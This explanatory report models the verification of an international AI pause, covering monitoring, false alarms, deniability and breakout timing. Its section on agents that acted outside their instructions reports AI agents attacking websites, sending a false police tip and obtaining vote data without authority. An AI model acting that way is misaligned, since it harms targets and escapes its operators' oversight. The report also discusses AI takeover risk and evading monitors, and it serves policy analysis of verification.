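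Correlation between the sensors also makes cheating easier to hide, because a disguise that works on the camera will often work on the meter. With these numbers, at least one of the two sensors detects a violation 72% of the time, compared with 84% if they were independent. An informant or a sample of the cluster's records would be better corroboration than another measure of electricity, even if no more accurate.

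Officials who trust the same sensor can still disagree about an alarm. An official who thought there was a 1% chance that the rival was cheating should raise that estimate to 6% after the alarm, while one who started at 30% should raise it to 72%. A government that accuses a rival may therefore convince its own hawks but not its allies.

### Access that reveals too much

Inspectors could settle many of these doubts by going inside, but an honest state may still have good reasons to keep them out. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a state that may arm in secret and a rival that may respond by attacking it or building up its own forces. The first state can open itself to monitoring or stay closed, in which case the rival must rely on its own intelligence. Opening raises p but may also show the rival where to strike.

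An agreement has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which in a closed agreement means:

δ[λ + p(1 − λ)]M ≥ δλG − E

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within one period, G is what success would add to the cheating state's position, E is the cost of trying, and M is what the two states save by avoiding conflict. In the model, a success becomes known at once, so the rival learns of the programme either from an alarm or from its success.

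Suppose the two states have 20 to share. Conflict would leave the monitoring state with 12 and the other with 5, so an agreement saves M = 3. If the other state ran a successful secret programme, it would get 15 from conflict instead of 5, so G = 10. With δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1 and E = 0.2, p must be at least 18%.

Inspections must also not teach the monitoring state so much that it prefers to attack or arm instead of keeping the agreement. In this example, the agreement can hold only if inspections raise that state's value from conflict from 12 to no more than about 14.2. If the access needed to reach 18% would raise it to 15, no agreement is possible, even though both states would gain from restraint.

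If openness carried no such risk, an agreement would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a violator would gain only what it could have gained without the agreement. But the model has no false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman note would make agreements harder to sustain. It also assumes periods short enough for the rival to react before a violator has armed very much, and a fast AI breakout might not allow that.

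Iraq after 1991 illustrates the conflict between the two requirements. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspections thorough enough to clear Iraq would have endangered its ruler. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although a disarmed Iraq had the same reason to obstruct. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict the 2003 war would have been avoided. That is hard to know, because Washington wanted to remove Saddam as well as his weapons.

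Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because verifying those limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

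In the 1980s American negotiators proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere and at any time, then concluded that the United States could not accept such inspections of its own facilities. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections for the INF Treaty. The United States also devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Such a sensor raises p while revealing little else. Many AI verification proposals aim to do the same.

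### Where AI computing fits

In 2023 Vaynman and Tristan Volpe asked why states have managed to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. They compared 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period, on two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how its makers develop it, where its owners deploy it and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When use is wide, an inspector checking one weapon is more likely to learn about others.

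| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few monitoring problems | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: agreements that rely on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

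The military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in silos and building larger rockets for space, so American analysts could distinguish them. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites with making the missile agreements of the 1970s possible. Vaynman and Volpe add that the space rockets themselves had become easier to distinguish from missiles.

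By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections that could settle such disputes could also reveal too much about American spacecraft.

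Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join the technologies with almost no arms control agreements, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both armies and companies will use them for many purposes. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of possession. A government could then respond only after the harm was done, which would probably be too late in a breakout.

Their forecast for AI goes beyond their data, which exclude components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons. AI chips resemble both. Daley places large-scale computing between missiles in silos and biotechnology, because a training cluster is a physical industrial site whose uses are hard to tell apart. What the chips at a known site are computing is as hard to judge from outside as the work in the Soviet biological weapons plants was, but their number is easier to check,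 like the number of warships in a fleet. An agreement that only had to count chips would therefore be easier to verify than one that had to check what they were doing.

### Better monitoring and better spying

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argued that new sensors and AI can improve arms control monitoring without making agreement more likely, because the information that reassures one state can harm the other.

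In August 2026 Daley applied this argument to AI verification. If forty clusters report each week only whether they carried out a large training run, the rival receives 2,080 answers a year. By combining these with data on power use, hiring and chip deliveries, it might work out how often a laboratory trains new models and how reliable its computing is. It can also keep the data and analyse them again years later with better AI.

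A state that fears monitoring will be used for spying will hand over less data, which leaves its rival less certain and likely to ask for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires still more access, which makes the first state more worried about spying. A better monitoring system can therefore reduce the number of agreements that both sides would accept. Daley bases this argument on arms control history and does not measure the effect. The INF negotiations show that a well-designed instrument can make access acceptable again.

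Privacy-preserving verification tries to do the same for AI. Privacy matters because full declarations of computing use would contain laboratories' algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and using a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the evidence without exposing it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device much like the traffic recorders discussed earlier.

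Harack and colleagues judge that governments cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic and include rapid algorithmic progress and military and intelligence use of AI. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons.

Cryptography may reduce disclosure further. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Ideally, checking the proof would also take much less time than repeating the computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites known limits on such fast checks for some computations that use outside sources, even when privacy is not required. Its examples come from medicine and drug discovery, but an arms inspector would also want to check a large computation quickly.

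Daley accepts that a good protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, but it cannot limit what a rival's spies infer from other sources or determine how much doubt Washington and Beijing should tolerate. He therefore wants the inspected side to be able to check what each monitoring channel collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls filterability. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this can be done across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

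These methods help only at sites that both governments know about, and five years is a long wait when AI is advancing quickly.

### Deniability as a strategy

A state that intends to cheat can exploit ambiguity. Before starting a forbidden run, it might set up a commercial project that needs the same chips, as a cover story. It might also seek plausible deniability, the ability to disown an act because others cannot prove who ordered it. For example, it could leave the run to a contractor and blame the company if inspectors found it, or say that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, had started the work without authority.

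If an excuse works equally well for a cheat and for a country that has complied, it reduces the effective values of p and q in the same proportion. In the earlier example with p = 0.5, q = 0.05 and δ = 0.95, a two-year race after each alarm no longer deters cheating if excuses succeed more than about 41% of the time. Permanent racing still deters cheating even if excuses succeed 94% of the time. Deniability therefore pushes governments towards severe punishments, which do the most damage when an alarm is false. Cheats are also likely to have better excuses than the innocent, because they can prepare in advance.

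A treaty could hold a state responsible for any forbidden run on its territory, whoever or whatever started it. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has similarly refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, argues that responsibility belongs to the people who designed an agent's instructions, gave it authority and controlled the evidence. Under such a treaty, governments would gain nothing by blaming a contractor or an agent, and they would have a reason to supervise their laboratories closely. But accidents would bring the same punishment as deliberate violations, and for a country that meant to comply, an accident would be as damaging as a false alarm.

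### Agents that acted outside their instructions

The excuse that an AI agent acted alone is believable because several did in 2026. In each case below, days or months passed before the operator noticed or outsiders learned of it.

| Incident | When agents acted | Discovery or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face | July 11–13 | OpenAI detected it on July 19 |
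| An Anthropic model sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website | July 18 | Anthropic disclosed it on October 9, after 83 days |
| Agents tried to break into the website of Library and Archives Canada | May 28 and June 9 | Researchers reported it to the Canadian government on September 28, four months after the first attempt |

The Hugging Face dates come from AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, and the others from the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). Transluce, the research group that reported the Canadian case, said the attempts were consistent with activity it had recently attributed to OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently link them to the company. It could see what had happened to the website but could not establish from that whose agents were responsible or what anyone had told them to do.

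Britain's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The testers deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards, so this rate does not apply to ordinary products. The results still show that agents can cross boundaries without being told to, even when a government institute is supervising them.

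Some accidents look political because of their target or timing. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed data on US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* reported that in October Anthropic said Claude had obtained aggregate vote counts from Georgia "without being asked to" during an internal statistics project. More than a million people there had already voted early. If a Chinese company's agent had done either of these things, Washington would have had to consider whether Beijing had ordered it.

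IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on 59 public incidents, listed by the AI security company Manifold Security, in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. A government that relied on such disclosures would learn of about half the incidents too late to respond within ten weeks. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. The list excludes undisclosed incidents, so the typical delay may be longer.

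On October 16, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that separates accidents of this kind from attacks. It defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight without direction from an operator or an adversary. The definition could help a company investigate its own systems, but a rival government would find it hard to apply because the accused side holds the instructions and logs needed to determine whether anyone directed the agent.

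Suppose investigators think a prohibited run was equally likely to be an accident or government policy, and the accused government produces records showing that nobody ordered it. If such records exist after 90% of genuine accidents, but a government that planned the violation could forge them 60% of the time, the records raise the probability that the run was an accident only from 50% to 60%. If the other side already held digital fingerprints of the original records, and this cut successful forgery to 10%, the probability would rise to 90%.

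The scale of a violation can also help to tell the explanations apart. None of these incidents was a training run of the size that a pause would forbid. An agent might misuse a website before anyone notices, but a large run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, which would give their operators many chances to stop it. The longer it continued, the harder it would be to believe that no official knew.

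A government that claims it trained a prohibited model by accident could also offer to destroy the model under inspection. Doing so would take little from an honest government, which never meant to train it, but would deprive a cheat of what it broke the agreement to obtain. The test fails if the cheat has kept a copy, and inspectors would struggle to prove that no copy exists.

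## A worked model of an AI pause with secret breakout

Monitoring protects a pause only if it detects a violation early enough for the other government to respond and both governments are willing to pay for the monitoring. In November 2026, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, combined these two requirements in one model of an AI pause.

### The game and its payoffs

Two countries, a leader and a follower, consider a 36-month pause. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then secretly chooses whether to pause or advance. If only one advances, the monitoring may produce a finding that both governments see. The other country then either restarts its own programme or keeps waiting. A country that has begun a secret advance cannot call it off, and the game has no later rounds.

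The payoffs used so far (C = 2.5, T = 3.2, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6) come from this model. Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. The countries share control equally unless one makes an unanswered breakout and takes all of it. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

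C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Each country gains C − R = 1.5 from the pause, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs.

### How much monitoring deters

Suppose monitoring would produce an average of m findings per month during a secret breakout, and the response window is w months. In a very short time t, the chance of no finding is 1 − mt. Over the whole window, these chances multiply to e^(−mw), so monitoring catches a breakout in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw).

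A violator gets R if the other side catches it in time and T if not. Both countries have already paid for the monitoring, so its cost does not affect this choice. Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

C ≥ e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R

Subtracting R from both sides gives e^(−mw)(T − R) ≤ C − R, and taking logarithms gives the deterrence condition:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w ≈ 0.383 / w

With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. The chance of timely detection is then (T − C)/(T − R), or about 32%. In the repeated game without false alarms, a 2.5% yearly chance of detection was enough, because a cheater risked losing many future years of restraint. Here a single breakout decides the outcome, so deterrence requires much better detection.

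Monitoring must also be worth paying for. Let η be the cost to each country of one unit of m. A country joins only if C − ηm ≥ R, which gives the participation limit:

m ≤ (C − R) / η

Gan sets η at 27, so the countries will pay for at most 0.056 findings per month. At the start of the pause, the monitoring needed for deterrence costs each country 0.86. That leaves it with 1.64, compared with 1.0 from racing.

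Both conditions can hold only if the response window is long enough:

w ≥ η × ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / (C − R) ≈ 6.9 months

With a shorter window, the burden of deterrence would outweigh the benefit of the pause. Even with a longer window, both countries will race if each expects the other to, so the conditions make a pause possible but do not guarantee it.

### Deterring is not preventing

At the deterrence threshold, monitoring would stop 32% of breakout attempts, and the other 68% would succeed. This is enough to deter a country because a 32% chance of falling back to a race makes attempting a breakout no better than restraint.

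This matters if the monitoring country has misjudged its rival. If a breakout were worth 4.0 to China instead of 3.2, cheating would be worth 3.05 on average and restraint 2.5. China would then cheat and probably get away with it. A government might also underestimate its chance of being caught, or a military agency might start a programme without its leaders' approval.

Preventing a breakout costs much more than deterring one. If x is the highest chance of a successful breakout that the countries will tolerate, m must be at least ln(1/x)/w. For x = 10% and a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.19 findings per month, six times the deterrent level. This would cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain from the pause. Even if both countries spent their whole gain on monitoring, a breakout at the start would succeed 51% of the time.

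### Why the window shrinks

The follower in Gan's example is six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from the leader's models and methods. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's progress at first. When the leader stops, the narrowing gap leaves less to copy, so the last part of the catch-up is slow. If the follower's own research stayed at its initial speed, catching up would take about 16 months. Growing computing power and better models speed up that research and shorten the time to 12 months.

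While both countries honour the pause, neither country's AI improves, but both keep installing chips for customers and safety research. Gan assumes that installed computing doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so research speed doubles every year. A secret programme launched in month 12 therefore has the same gap to close as one launched at the start, but can do research twice as fast.

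| Month in which the breakout begins | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Monitoring cost to each country | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

*The race is worth 1.0, so both countries refuse the monitoring in the last row.*

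Gan calls this the agreement's clock. The catch-up time falls to the minimum of 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the countries will not pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout. A fixed standard of inspection can fail even earlier. Finding a violation after ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause, but a follower that breaks out in month 12 will overtake the leader in less than ten months.

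The assumed growth in computing, doubling every six months and so quadrupling every year, may be too fast. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI's computing power grew about that quickly, but that the world's stock of AI computing only tripled in 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the follower's computing tripled each year and its catch-up time still began at 12 months, Gan's equations would put the end of support at roughly month 23. However, the model depends on the follower's own growth, and world totals may be a poor guide to China.

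AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that unused computing capacity built up during a pause could also lead to very fast AI progress once an agreement dissolves. The group's own Plan A includes a five-year pause, more than three times as long as Gan's baseline supports.

Negotiators could instead fix the response window and adjust the limits to preserve it. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong, takes this idea from the former Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Limits on models and chips would keep a violator an estimated two to three years away from dangerous capabilities. The margin is wide because the estimate could be badly wrong. If the breakout time fell, the authority in charge could reduce the number of chips any one organisation may hold, or order developers to destroy their most capable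 models. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop falling if the follower's computing stopped growing. Governments would find such limits harder to accept than a pause in training, because the limits would also restrict ordinary AI services.

### What moves the date

Small changes in the example move the end of support by many months.

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
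|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Diffusion provides 61% of the follower's initial progress | 8.0 |
| Follower has as much computing as the leader but is six months behind | Cannot start |
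| Equal rivals, and a six-month lead is decisive | Cannot start |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

If monitoring costs half as much, support lasts until month 31.8. From then on, a breakout could not succeed before the pause is scheduled to end, so the model no longer applies.

If the leader needs a month of preparation before it can restart, the supportable pause is about four months shorter. Keeping chips and staff ready could therefore lengthen the supportable pause as much as better sensors would, although the rival might mistake those preparations for a breakout.

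A pause between similar rivals is harder to sustain because diffusion fades as the follower catches up, while the follower's own research keeps getting faster. A follower with as much computing as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which the countries could afford only if the unit cost of monitoring fell by more than a third.

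The real lead is uncertain. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses these judgments as inputs. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reports that a US Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. Whether an eight-month lag is enough for a pause depends on the follower's computing power. In the model without diffusion, a pause could start only if the lag were at least 11.6 months against a follower with as much computing power as the leader, 7.3 months against one with half as much, and 4.9 months against one with a quarter.

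If the two countries have equally capable AI, a secret advance puts the violator ahead immediately, so no monitoring can catch the violator before it takes the lead. A pause is then possible only if a small lead is not enough to win.

The baseline also makes a generous assumption about cheating by the leader. Gan derives the follower's window from the simulation but assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader. If growing computing shortens that response time too, and a leader's breakout is decisive after 12 months' worth of full-speed progress, support ends at month 12.4.

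Matched safety research extends the pause by making it safer. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause by 32%. The same cut lowers the 10% chance assumed in the payoffs to 6.8% and raises C to 2.6. The pause is then worth more and cheating gains less, so a response window of 5.4 months is enough. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

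The model assumes that safety research does not improve AI capability. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and thinks regulators would struggle to separate them. It proposes that companies publish their safety work so that their competitors also get any capability gains. In a pause between rivals, a secret programme could use those published gains too.

### When retaliation is too dangerous

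A finding deters a breakout only if the other country would really restart. It would do so when R exceeds S, which in terms of the underlying values means:

(chance of surviving a race) × (value of the control recovered) > extra development cost + expected loss from the extra risk

In the baseline, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so restarting is better.

The 40% risk of catastrophe in a race is much lower than in the scenario Gan used for the speed of AI progress. In that scenario, from AI Futures Project, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. This becomes an 80% chance of catastrophe in Gan's simulation if both countries race from the start. Restarting would then recover control worth only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the extra development alone would subtract 0.6, so the leader would rather let the follower go ahead. A follower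 that understands this has nothing to fear from a finding, so no amount of monitoring deters it.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous. After 6.1 months, the threat to restart becomes credible and can sustain the pause until month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the countries would need some other penalty, or enough trust to do without one.

A much lower risk creates the opposite problem. If full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat to end the pause is credible from the start, but the pause prevents less harm, so the countries will give up less to protect it. Support ends at month 0.1. In this model, AI must be dangerous enough to justify a pause, but not so dangerous that neither side would dare to end one.

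The benefits of the pause also depend on whether the first country to complete its AI programme ends the danger from the other's. Gan finds that a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe if the first country does this, and a 79% chance if the other programme continues to completion.

### The assumptions that matter most

In the model, a breakout is decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader, but in Gan's simulation the follower's lead is temporary. Suppose the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months. The follower gets ahead but then has nobody to copy, and its own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only reaching that milestone first mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.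 The clock therefore applies to a lead that a country can use before it disappears, for example to disable its rival's data centres.

Gan says that no evidence guides the payoffs assigned to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also a chosen number. The result is sensitive to both. If T were above about 3.9 instead of 3.2, the pause could not start at the baseline cost. The assumed speed of AI progress has little effect. Doubling the time that full-speed development takes, from 18 to 36 months, moves the end of support only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

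Gan also solves each review separately and keeps C at 2.5 throughout. Governments that expected support to run out at month 18.9 would value the pause less from the beginning, which could end it sooner. Repeated renewal could instead prolong it by giving both sides more future cooperation to lose. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it remains unclear which conditions should determine when the limits are relaxed.

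The model's monitoring cost covers resources but not lost security, although Harack and colleagues list the conflict between transparency and security among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. Suppose the security lost by giving inspectors access added 0.3 to each country's cost. With the other numbers unchanged, the shortest workable window would rise from 6.9 to 8.6 months, and support would end at about month 12.

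Findings in the model arrive at random, so every secret programme is equally easy to find. If half of all secret programmes could never produce a finding, and a country did not know whether its own was one of them, deterring it would take 0.084 findings per month at the start, which is more than the 0.056 that the countries will pay for. A country that knew its programme was undetectable would not be deterred.

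### Adding false alarms

In the model, every finding is true. Gan notes that false findings could make cooperation harder but does not calculate their effect. The calculations below are not from the paper; they add false alarms to its example in the simplest way.

Suppose each month of full compliance carries a 1% chance of a false alarm that ends the pause and starts a race. The chance that this happens within 36 months is 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30%. Each country then gets R instead of C in about 30% of cases, so its expected gain from the pause falls from 1.5 to about 1.05. If T is unchanged, the chance of timely detection needed to deter secret breakout rises from 32% to about 52.5%.

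| False-alarm probability per month | Chance of false collapse in 36 months | Timely detection needed to deter | Shortest workable response window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 31.8% | 6.9 months |
| 0.1% | 3.5% | 34.2% | 7.8 months |
| 0.5% | 16.5% | 43.1% | 12.1 months |
| 1% | 30.4% | 52.5% | 19.3 months |
| 2% | 51.7% | 67.1% | 41.4 months |

*All rows use the standard payoffs and η = 27.*

False alarms raise the amount of monitoring needed and reduce what the countries will pay for it. With a false-alarm rate of 1% a month, the shortest workable window is longer than the 12 months available at the start, and the pause could begin only if the cost, η, fell from 27 to about 17. At the original cost, the pause could not begin with a false-alarm rate much above 0.5% a month.

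This simple version overstates the damage because it treats a collapse in month 35 as if the earlier months of safety research had been worthless, and it assumes that false alarms never interrupt a breakout. If false alarms were just as likely during a 12-month breakout, they would provide some of the deterrence, and the required chance of true detection would be about 46%.

Investigating alarms before restarting would help, but it uses up part of the response window. Suppose an investigation takes six weeks, clears 80% of false alarms and never clears a real violator. The monthly risk of false collapse falls to 0.2%, and the shortest workable window falls to 8.8 months. With six weeks added for the investigation, the catch-up time must be at least 10.2 months, so the pause is supportable until about month 6. If the investigators also cleared one violator in five, the pause could not start.

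## Other models of the AI race and the value they give to verification

In Gan's model, better verification makes a breakout less likely to succeed. In other models of the AI race, it can reassure a rival that would rather not race, shorten a cheater's head start, or have no effect.

### When the race can end in any year

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, modelled two identical countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace people in most economic and military work. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates,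 the other is first with probability x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country causes both a shared harm, H. In the notation used here:

C = (A + B)/2

T = (1 − x)A + xB − H

R = (A + B)/2 − H

S = xA + (1 − x)B − H

The expected gain from a better chance of being first is G = (0.5 − x)(A − B). Then T − C = G − H, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma when G exceeds H. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, G is 2. If H is 1, accelerating alone yields 7 and mutual restraint yields 6. If H is 3, accelerating alone yields 5, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is still an equilibrium too, because R exceeds S by G however large the harm is.

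In the repeated version, any round may produce AGI, which ends the game. Abraham and colleagues leave out impatience, so δ is simply the chance that a round passes without AGI. The countries also earn interim returns in each such round, written here as C′, T′ and R′. The threat of permanent acceleration sustains restraint when:

H + [δ/(1 − δ)](C′ − R′) ≥ (1 − δ)G + δ(T′ − R′)

If interim returns are the same whatever the countries do, this condition reduces to H ≥ (1 − δ)G. With G = 2 and H = 1, restraint can last if the chance of AGI in each round is at most 50%. A country that cheats has an advantage for only one round, and AGI may not arrive in that round.

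Abraham and colleagues emphasise that a long race favours cooperation if restraint brings higher interim returns than mutual acceleration. But faster development may earn more money. If C′ = 1, R′ = 1.2, T′ = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, the left side is −0.8 and the right side is 0.47, so restraint fails. In this case, a long wait for AGI encourages racing, because both countries would profit for years before the harm arrived.

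The model assumes that each country sees the other's acceleration after one round. A simple extension shows how much detection restraint would need. If interim returns do not differ and each round of cheating is detected with probability p, the condition is:

p ≥ [(1 − δ)/δ] × (G/H − 1)

With G = 2 and H = 1, the probability of detection, p, must be at least 11% if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, 25% if the chance is 20%, and 50% if it is one in three. If the annual chance is 50%, detection must be certain. Verification may therefore become inadequate as AGI approaches.

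### Reassuring a rival that prefers restraint

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing to build artificial superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, is self-defeating under two assumptions used to justify it. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A nuclear-armed rival might therefore attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and anyone who controlled it could overpower their own democracy.

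A government that took these dangers seriously would prefer mutual restraint to winning alone, but it would still race if it expected its rival to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their example, C = 10, T = 2, R = 1 and S = 0, if we read the off-diagonal entries in their table in the order that fits their argument.

Let b be the probability a government assigns to its rival's restraint. Restraint is at least as good as racing when:

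bC + (1 − b)S ≥ bT + (1 − b)R

b ≥ (R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)] = 1/9 ≈ 11%

Neither government in this game wants to cheat, so verification only has to keep each government's confidence above the critical level, rather than deter cheating. Katzke and Futerman therefore conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still enable cooperation.

The critical belief depends on the payoffs. They argue that it falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, but the formula depends on C − T and R − S. If C and T rise together, the gap widens but the critical belief stays the same. In the RAND model with H = 3, the formula gives G/H, or 67%.

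Another example in *The Manhattan Trap* implies a much stricter standard. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were at least 90% sure that China would too.

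Suppose the United States starts out 50% sure that China has no project. If inspections that would detect a project half the time find nothing, its confidence rises to 67%. For finding nothing to raise its confidence to 90%, the inspections would have to detect a project about 89% of the time.

### How much head start a cheat gets

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a proposed security processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could report how the chip was used or block forbidden uses. In the paper's model of an agreement based on such devices, each of two powers either complies or secretly cheats. Once one discovers the other's cheating, both race until one wins or a catastrophe destroys the value of winning for both.

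Mutual restraint is worth 1. Winning is worth v, losing is worth nothing, and the race has a probability d of ending in catastrophe. If the first country to cheat wins with probability h, provided there is no catastrophe, the agreement is stable when:

v(1 − d)h < 1

Better verification shortens the head start and brings h closer to one half. Aarne and Petrie suggest v = 1.5 and d = 10%, which makes the agreement stable if h is below 74%. They base d partly on a survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They set d higher than 5% because they are considering a race without coordination.

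The value of winning matters more than this adjustment. With d at 5%, the threshold for h is still 70%, but with v = 2 and d = 10% it falls to 56%. Above v = 2.2, even immediate detection would not be enough, because the cheat would still have an even chance of winning the race that followed. Aarne and Petrie estimate that v would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to how much they held. Their more hopeful result depends on states being fairly content with what they already have.

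They also acknowledge that a state would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI. If defeat without catastrophe were worth 0.2 instead of zero, racing would be less frightening, and the threshold in their main example would fall from 74% to about 70%.

The leader may also refuse to join. With v = 1.5 and d = 10%, a country with an 80% chance of winning expects 1.08 from a race, slightly more than the 1 it would get from the agreement. If d were 20%, it would expect 0.96 and prefer to join. The weaker country could offer concessions that made restraint worth more than 1 to the leader.

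The same model helps compare devices that only monitor chips with devices that also limit their use. Under monitoring alone, the victim's own chips are unrestricted, so it can respond quickly. That keeps h close to one half, but a violation could then set off a sudden race using all the computing power the agreement had held back.

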